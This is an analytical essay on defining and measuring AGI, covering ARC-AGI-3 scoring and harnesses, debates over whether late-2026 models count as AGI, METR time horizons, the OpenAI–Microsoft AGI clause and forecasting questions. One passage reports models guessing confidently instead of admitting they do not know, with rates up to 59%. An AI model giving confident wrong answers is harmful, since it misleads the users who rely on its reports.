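A good score is harder to interpret when the substitute comes with the system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 player whose neural network never trains on the games it plays. Instead, the player saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files that it can reread when its context window is full. Its best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Burnell and colleagues would probably count these notes as lasting memory rather than a substitute for it, because they want testers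 to ignore how a system stores information and measure only how well it keeps track of things over time.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised the same issue about people. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes every address he needs in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, since he uses it as other people use their brains.

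If having a capacity means being able to do what people do with it, Clark and Chalmers's view is the natural one, and the files should count as memory to the extent that they do what human memory does. They may not do as much. Files worked for a nine-hour competition run, but after a year in an office, a system would have to realise that it needed a note and find the right one among many thousands. Some skills are also hard to write down, and even very good instructions couldn't replace a pianist's ten years of practice.

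### ARC-AGI-3 step by step

Most of these problems affect how to interpret ARC-AGI-3, though its designers took precautions against several. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The instructions to a model say only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit its moves. It has to try things, notice what changes, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. The designers use no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. The first level of a game is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what it has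 learned. A level must be hard enough that random play solves it no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

To make preparation harder, the foundation keeps 110 games private and makes only 25 public. The private games are more difficult, and many work in ways the public ones don't. Official scores come from half of the private games, and the foundation reserves the other half for its competition.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs:

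level score = (human moves ÷ system's moves)²

"Human moves" is the number taken by the median person who completed the level. If that person took 10 moves and the system took 20, the system gets 25% for the level, and if it took 100, it gets 1%. A cap prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures elsewhere. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

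A system that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would therefore score 6.7%. In March 2026 no leading model reached even 1%:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
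| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the GPT-6.2 figures from ARC Prize. Mowshowitz gives the Fable score in another post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

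Only scores from the same harness are comparable, which many people missed in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, set Astra's 99.9% on the adapted harness against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement for a few months. The choice of harness also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness, 34 points more than its best result on the standard one.

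ARC Prize defended the standard harness when OpenAI published its July results. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize argued that a fair comparison needs one setup with no provider-specific settings. OpenAI could answer that a uniform setup is still unfair if it discards one model's reasoning. Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores and labelled them.

How Astra played is better evidence of its ability than its percentage score. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves remained. On the adapted harness, it needed about half as many moves per level as the median successful person. A program that tries moves blindly, as the winners of an early trial competition in 2025 largely did, can't finish levels in so few moves. The result surprised the designers, who had expected machines to need far more exploration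 than people even when they eventually won.

We can reasonably conclude that Astra can explore a small, unfamiliar world, work out its rules and plan within them. We don't yet know whether it can do the same in larger, messier worlds, and Marcus considers the robustness of this ability the key unknown. Other games provide a little evidence. OpenAI says that even the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ends. But that game is a sequel, and the model had presumably read a lot about the original.

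The ARC Prize Foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. The foundation's games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. An adult starting a new job also has to work out unstated rules, but those rules change, colleagues have their own aims, and nobody tells them when they have succeeded. The games also leave out most of the two lists of human capacities, including understanding speech, recognising emotions and remembering something from last month.

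### The model or the whole system?

Astra's two scores raise the question of what has the capacity. Both came from the same neural network, so someone who wants to judge the model alone might say that the second score measures OpenAI's software engineering.

Company secrecy is only one reason Burnell and colleagues prefer to judge the whole system. Testers may also be unable to separate a product's parts cleanly. Even if they could, testing the model alone would not show users how the product will behave, because nobody uses the model in isolation. Similarly, the human brain consists of modules with different functions, but we don't ask how intelligent a person would be without some of them.

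The drawback, as they admit, is that a person would then become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 have a different worry, that a harness can contain the intelligence of the people who built it. The builders of the Duke harness, for example, had studied only three of the public games. Their strategies carried over almost perfectly to one unfamiliar game and not at all to another, so the 97.1% partly reflects luck in which game came up. The same problem arises in the competition. Faisal reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 track scored 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. The comparison is rough because the two played different private games under different rules, and it doesn't show that the winning entry is as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra in general. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model, while the winning entry is a system that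 engineers assembled for these games.

Yet what counts as part of the model rather than the harness keeps changing. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which users first applied to models from outside. OpenAI later built it into o1, and it now counts as part of the model. Keeping the reasoning from one move to the next may also become part of the model.

It seems best to judge the whole system, provided its developers fix the harness before they know the tasks and use the same harness throughout. The settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score meet the second requirement reasonably well, since OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A maze-solving program that an engineer wrote for a particular game would not meet it. If the system writes the program itself during the test, the program should count as the system's own work. In a further trial, Astra could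 run code, and it wrote a maze solver for one game and added routines for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. But the human players had no notepad or computer to program, so that trial can't show how Astra compares with them.

The condition also rules out adding up a model's successes across different harnesses, such as one for puzzles, another for office work and a third for conversation. AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them, and the same is true of one model in three harnesses.

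### DeepMind's rules for testing

Burnell and colleagues propose five rules for the tasks in a test of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 follows some of them much better than others:

| Rule | How far ARC-AGI-3 follows it |
|---|---|
| Target specific abilities | Partly; exploring, modelling, goal-setting and planning all go into one score |
| Hold the tasks out of public view | Yes, for the 110 private games |
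| Have an independent party check the tasks and results | Partly; the foundation is independent of the developers it tests, but designs the games itself |
| Vary the difficulty for humans | Partly; the levels get harder, but the foundation rejects games that people find too hard |
| Vary the structure and format | Hardly; every game uses moves on a coloured grid |

The first rule would help explain failures. If a player never finishes a game, its score doesn't show whether it misunderstood the aim or understood it but planned badly. A separate test could state the aim and measure only the planning. Even with such narrow tests, Burnell and colleagues say that anyone who plans to use a system for a particular job must also test it on that job.

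When a test is kept secret, outsiders can't inspect its questions, which is one reason for the third rule. An auditor could confirm that a private test of memory really requires memory without publishing any of the questions. A test can also become less secret as it is used. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send its private games through the developer's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that they will leak. It therefore keeps the competition games separate and gives them to very few partners.

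The rule about difficulty matters because a model can score very well on a test made up only of problems that are hard for people, yet be unable to count the mugs in a picture. A test with only easy problems is also inadequate, since it can't distinguish an ordinary adult's ability from an expert's.

Burnell and colleagues want different formats because incidental details of presentation can raise or lower a score, for people as well as machines. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. Most get it right when the cards represent four drinkers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be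 over the legal age, although the logic is the same. A tester's conclusion about whether most adults can reason about simple rules would therefore depend on which version the tester used.

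## Does any system meet the strong category today?

The best AI models of late 2026 probably have most human cognitive capacities at about the level of an ordinary adult, which would make them strong AI by the working definition. But nobody has measured this directly, and they fall short of stricter definitions. People argued for much of 2026 about whether AGI had arrived, often without saying which definition they meant.

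### The case that AGI has arrived

The most careful argument for "yes" is a 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they think we should ask no more of a machine than we ask of a person. No human is perfect or can do every cognitive task, so they don't require either of AGI. They also don't require it to work like a brain or surpass human ability.

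Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the leading language models had already passed the first two tiers. They argued that failing the third can't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, because hardly any human reaches it. They also answered other objections by comparing models with people. People have false memories, so they didn't accept that making things up rules out general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it, so they didn't accept that lacking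 a body rules it out either.

This consistency is the best part of the argument, because it rules out any requirement that most people would fail. The tiers are less convincing as evidence of breadth because, as with Chollet's example of chess, we can infer much less from a gold medal in mathematics about a machine's other abilities than about a teenager's. The Hawking example is a good reason not to require movement, but Hawking could remember a conversation from the previous year, which a model might not be able to do.

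*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The switch matters because many people expect AGI to do things such as replace workers, and a model could be intelligent in many areas without doing that.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas has a different reason for saying yes. He told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world. Language doesn't have this role in people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models. This would explain why training on one task produced such broad systems, but not how broad they are.

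The claims that drew the most attention came from company executives. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He did not give an exact date, saying that most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, GPT-6 Astra or the next one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

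On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and his post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained the model (The Next Web, 2026). Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). He clearly did, but that doesn't make his claim false.

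A bigger problem is that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society points out. Huang had also made the same claim in March (Kahn, 2026), when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). If AGI already existed then, it can't have arrived with Astra in September.

### The case that it has not

Forrester quotes Marcus's reply to Huang that the post offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus makes a fuller argument with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to the *Nature* comment. They think Chen and colleagues confuse good results on tests with intelligence. A model trained for well-known tests may do badly when a real situation differs only slightly from the tests.

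Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons that had learned to pick out photographs with people in them could do the same with photographs they had never seen. In their view, this result doesn't show abstract or flexible reasoning. But behaviour alone is enough to show that pigeons aren't broadly intelligent, because they would fail almost any other task we gave them. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about a model that also does well on thousands of other tasks.

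Quattrociocchi and colleagues also give a stronger example, in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. They present this as a difference in the underlying process, but it is also a difference in performance. Knowing when the evidence is too weak is part of metacognition, so even someone who cares only about what a system can do should count this as a weakness.

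Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast covers the whole economy, so it depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

In spring 2026, Todd reached the same conclusion by a different route. He applied four prominent definitions, those of DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI, and decided that the models of the time met none of them. They were superhuman at some things but worse than almost all humans at others, such as:

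- managing a project that takes more than a couple of days
- finding their way around websites, or piloting a drone
- running a vending machine while somebody tries to scam them
- learning from experience over a long period
- judging how confident to be in a statement

Some people told Todd that AI models already had the raw intelligence and only needed the right software around them. He replied that some of the gaps looked like gaps in basic skills, and that if nobody has built the right software yet, we don't yet have AGI. His second point is hard to deny if we judge whole systems, but it also means that better software could suddenly turn an existing model into AGI.

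Todd also worries that if people hear that AGI is here but their lives look much the same, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for systems that could do nearly everything humans do. This is a good reason to be careful with the term "AGI", but it isn't evidence about what the models can do.

The specialists who spoke to Information Age raised different objections. Toby Walsh said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive capabilities. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney didn't think the public evidence showed that Astra was AGI, since no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by.

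### Which disagreements are about facts?

A disagreement is about definitions rather than facts if another experiment would not help settle it. Walsh and Chen could agree about everything a model did over a year and still give different answers, because Walsh was asking about all human capacities and Chen about the general competence that individual people have. Walsh's remark is also compatible with Astra being strong AI by the working definition, which requires only most of those capacities.

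Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power on the simplest question. His objection is about how much a model needs in order to learn, so no test of what the finished model can do would resolve it. Chollet similarly defines intelligence as efficiency.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue, in part, that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and that Chen and colleagues weakened the term. But the early definitions never agreed, so there was no single original standard to weaken. Gubrud's definition was about work, while Pennachin and Goertzel's included worries and feelings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter, who were defining intelligence in general, not AGI specifically.

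Other parts of the dispute are factual, and some of the evidence has changed since early 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that AI's results in mathematics mostly came from searching and recombining existing techniques. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

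They also wrote that models depend heavily on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. That is still partly true, but Brockman told Stratechery that some of the instructions OpenAI painstakingly wrote for earlier models now make Astra's work worse. And Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games is hard to explain as the result of training on the test.

Ben Goertzel's assessment of Astra mixes the two kinds of disagreement. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark leaves open whether Astra can do everything Goertzel can, which is what matters for human-level AI. The second could be a factual claim, but only once someone specifies what counts as a creative spark.

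### Where the models exceed people

Mathematics is the clearest case. The Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture both have versions that a computer can check using a program called Lean. Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has one too. This hypothesis says that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve, and computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. Leading experts had failed to settle any of these questions, so the results are far above the level of an ordinary adult or even a typical mathematician.

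It is less clear how far these results support a claim about any one system. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work in total. Comparing one person with 10,000 agents seems as unfair as comparing one AI system with all of humanity. But even a very large team of ordinary adults would not have found the proof in a century, so the number of agents alone can't explain the result.

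The public models are also far ahead of most people in knowledge, languages and programming. They now also lead in some tasks they used to do badly. Brockman says Astra can fill in forms and move between web pages "often at superhuman speed", and AGI Society lists its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as 72.6%. Todd's complaint about websites therefore looks out of date. He also mentioned that leading models couldn't beat children at Pokémon, but GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished one of the games.

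In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers. From this one request, it produced a video with a twist ending, and Mollick thought the video was at the level of a human expert. One video is weak evidence of general creativity, but the task was open-ended and left the model to determine what would be good.

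### Where they still fall short

**Lasting learning.** Systems released since GPT-5 make up for poor long-term memory by writing notes and rereading them. Brockman cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and regards it as a detail whether it does so by changing the network's internal numbers or by keeping a scratchpad. He is surprised by how well the scratchpad has worked, since two years ago people in the field thought models would need extremely long contexts instead.

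This is a sensible way to judge a whole system, but it doesn't show that notes are good enough. A fair test would put a system and a new employee in the same office for six months and compare what each had learned. The best systems have a partial substitute for lasting memory, but until somebody runs such a test, we won't know whether it reaches the level of an ordinary adult.

**Knowing what they don't know.** The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess, rather than admit they don't know, when they can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

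These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they don't show how often it is wrong overall. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other ten, while another answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the other 60. The first gives about six wrong answers and the second about seven. The first is much worse at declining questions it can't answer but makes slightly fewer mistakes. A model that refused to answer anything would score 0%, so a low rate isn't proof of self-knowledge.

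The wide range shows that frequent guessing is avoidable in language models. It is harder to say whether 59% is below human level, because people often guess too, and the comparison depends on how often they would guess on the same questions.

Models can sometimes mark their own uncertainty when the task calls for it. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.1 reconstructed the library of the Italian writer Umberto Eco from videos, photographs and catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots and labelled each one "certain", "guess" or "unknown". The labels may not have been accurate, and checking them against the real shelves would be a good test of metacognition.

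The research group METR measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. That length is the time a human expert would need, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for 12 hours.

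tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5. The table sets them beside the figures that Huxiu gave for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

If the two sets are comparable, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold in just over a year, while the 80% horizon grew less than threefold. The models are taking on much longer tasks, but the length of the tasks they complete dependably is growing more slowly.

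In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

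METR (2026) evaluated the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, though still unlikely to be able to automate AI research completely. Tests hard enough to measure these systems are also running out. METR's hardest tasks could not establish an upper limit for Mythos 5, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure.

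Mollick is more optimistic. He says Astra and Fable 5.1 can reliably do weeks' worth of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". In one of his examples, Astra turned Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D action game, and had to decide what every place and monster looked like. The guidance matters because somebody has to notice when the work is going wrong. Mistakes also matter less in these projects than in a tax return, which one wrong figure can ruin.

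METR's results suggest a weakness compared with experts, but not compared with ordinary adults. The average adult couldn't do a 12-hour programming task at all, let alone half the time. To apply the working definition of strong AI, it would be more useful to know how well models manage the long projects that most adults can handle, such as moving house or organising a wedding.

### Verdicts by definition

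Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means AI that works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Childcare, for example, is paid work when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. The threshold can also move as AI improves. If machines do a job cheaply, the price of that work tends to fall, so the jobs that still need people make up a larger share of the economy's value.

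The best direct evidence on this definition comes from the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch is only one employer, and a research group's work isn't typical of the economy. But its work is largely reading, analysis and writing, which ought to suit language models better than most jobs.

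Mollick defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard. He thinks simple errors are no longer the main problem, but the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

The table applies five definitions. "Not measured" means no published result covers the whole definition, even if some cover parts of it.

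| Definition | GPT-5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Likely verdict, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten abilities reaches 100% | 57% | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Weakest ability reaches human level | 0% | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Most capacities at the median adult's level | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, narrowly |
| Expert level at most computer-based intellectual tasks | Not measured | Not measured | "Almost", according to Mollick | Not quite |
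| Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not measured | Below one employer's standard | Below one employer's standard | No |

Because each ability can earn at most ten points, any shortfall in memory keeps the average below 100%. Without that limit, a system might make up for having no lasting memory with extra points for superhuman mathematics, and the verdict based on the average could be different.

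If a system is judged by its lowest score, whether it meets the strong category depends partly on whether notes count as memory. If they do, the lowest score is no longer zero, but the system would still have to reach human level in everything else, including judging its own knowledge.

The "yes" in the third row is a judgement rather than a measurement, based on the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues. The best models are well above the ordinary adult in reasoning, problem solving and generating text. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of planning, which is one of the executive functions, and high scores on simple picture questions are evidence of perception. Models can also pass as human in conversation, which takes some social cognition. The other four faculties (learning, memory, attention and metacognition) are more doubtful, because models may do well on a short test of them and badly over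 several months.

Six out of ten is a narrow majority. The count could drop to five if generation should include controlling a body, or if a typed conversation is too easy a test of social cognition. Anyone who considers lasting memory essential will reject the verdict whatever the count.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had an arrangement under which the arrival of AGI could have shifted a great deal of money between them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened.

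The charter's definition was too vague for a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This test is easier to apply than most of the others, but it doesn't measure breadth. A narrow system that was extremely good at choosing advertisements might pass, and a strong AI would fail if its makers gave it away.

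In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't name the experts or give the definition they would use. A panel has an advantage over a declaration by one company, because OpenAI would presumably have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. But experts who disagree about what AGI means would probably disagree on a panel too. Their verdict could have resolved what the companies owed each other while leaving open whether the system was as capable as a human.

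The new agreement also made less depend on the verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced revised terms that removed the dependence on AGI:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
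|---|---|---|
| Sharing of revenue | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft stops paying OpenAI |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host access to OpenAI's models for developers | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can use any cloud provider |

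OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The companies replaced the question of whether AGI had arrived, which experts couldn't agree on, with dates that anyone can check. They did this before Brockman spoke of the AGI era in September, so the payments didn't depend on his being right.

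## How do the definitions change forecasts of strong AI?

In October 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2027 for "weakly general" AI and 2033 for general AI. Both forecasts come from the same site in the same month, so most of the six-year gap must come from the two questions' different definitions of "general".

### Two questions on Metaculus

Two Metaculus questions from 2020 each ask when a single AI system will be able to do four things. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* lists tasks that should be easy for "a typical college-educated human", a phrase from its rules quoted in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* *When will the first general AI system be devised*, by the forecaster Matthew Barnett, sets a much higher standard.

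| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to catch it out |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad question-and-answer test, and 90% on average |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
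| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from its instructions |

In a Winograd question, a test-taker might read that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, then have to say what is too big. The answer, the trophy, is obvious to anyone who knows how suitcases work.

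A question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets all four criteria, when a system's developers credibly say that it can meet them, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that a system meets them.

Around the end of 2024, the median forecast for weakly general AI was February 2027. By October 2025, the Metaculus forecast was 17 October 2027, still about two years away. Forecasts for general AI moved more. The Metaculus forecast moved from January 2032 in December 2024 to April 2030 in February 2025, but the forecast on Barnett's question was October 2033 by that autumn. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* recorded a forecast of April 2033 in February 2026.

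The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. In February 2025, the forecasters gave general AI only a 50% chance of arriving between October 2026 and April 2038.

### How a minor criterion can decide the outcome

Both questions were still open in February 2026. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a post in which Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria for weakly general AI as met. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd questions to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. However, the question requires one system to meet every criterion, so results from three different models don't satisfy it. Later models could presumably do all three, but someone still has to demonstrate this with a single model.

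Montezuma's Revenge was a sensible test to choose in 2020. The player has to collect keys and avoid traps for a long time before earning any points, so a program that learns only from its score gets very little guidance. AI companies have since moved on to newer games. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, so current models may well be able to handle a 1980s platform game. The forecasting question could still stay open because nobody has run the right trial with the right controls and published the result.

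An even odder condition, in the SAT criterion, is that the system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. This was meant to prevent contamination, but a current model may well have trained on more than that, and developers rarely say exactly what is in their training data. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still fail, or people outside the company might be unable to tell whether it had passed.

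The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, and no program ever won its silver medal. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, presumably because there was no longer a contest to award one. The question on weakly general AI avoids this problem by requiring only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but this leaves the type open to interpretation. Metaculus's administrators took it to mean a test with reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine. The students who mistook GPT-4.5 for a person probably would not qualify as such judges.

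A well-informed judge could also ask for something the developer's rules forbid. A public chatbot will refuse in a recognisable way, and the judge will know which partner is the machine. Someone who expects this should forecast a later date, even if they think the model can imitate a person.

Because of the model car criterion for general AI, a system that could do all the world's office work would fail if it couldn't control a robot's fingers. A forecast of 2033 may therefore be mostly a forecast about robots. Neither question requires a system to remember anything for months, so a moderate system could satisfy the easier one. The harder question could stay open for years after the arrival of strong AI, by the working definition.

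### Every task or every occupation?

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording can matter. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would reach various milestones. They released the results in January 2024. Two of the milestones sound almost identical:

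- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labour:** "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The forecasts were far apart:

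| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The gap of 69 years is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task that a nurse does, they can presumably do the whole job. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, and it might come earlier, since people also do many tasks that aren't part of any job.

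Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should give similar answers if they understand the questions in the same way.

One likely reason for the gap is that people who received the occupations question had to think about particular jobs first, including truck driver, surgeon and whichever job they expected machines to take over last. "Every task" may suggest a long list of separate exercises, while "surgeon" brings to mind a person who reassures a frightened patient and copes when an operation goes wrong. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that might explain a few years of the 69-year gap, hardly all of it.

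In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts recommends combining the two sets of answers, though with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Combining them makes sense if both groups were estimating the same event and the wording pushed their answers in opposite directions, but if they were imagining different events, the combined date wouldn't forecast either one. Even so, combining the answers would stop people from quoting 2047 as the experts' forecast without mentioning 2116.

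Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, misattributes to this survey Müller and Bostrom's older definition of high-level machine intelligence, which is the ability to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The gap would be much less puzzling with that wording, because "most professions" is easier than "all occupations".

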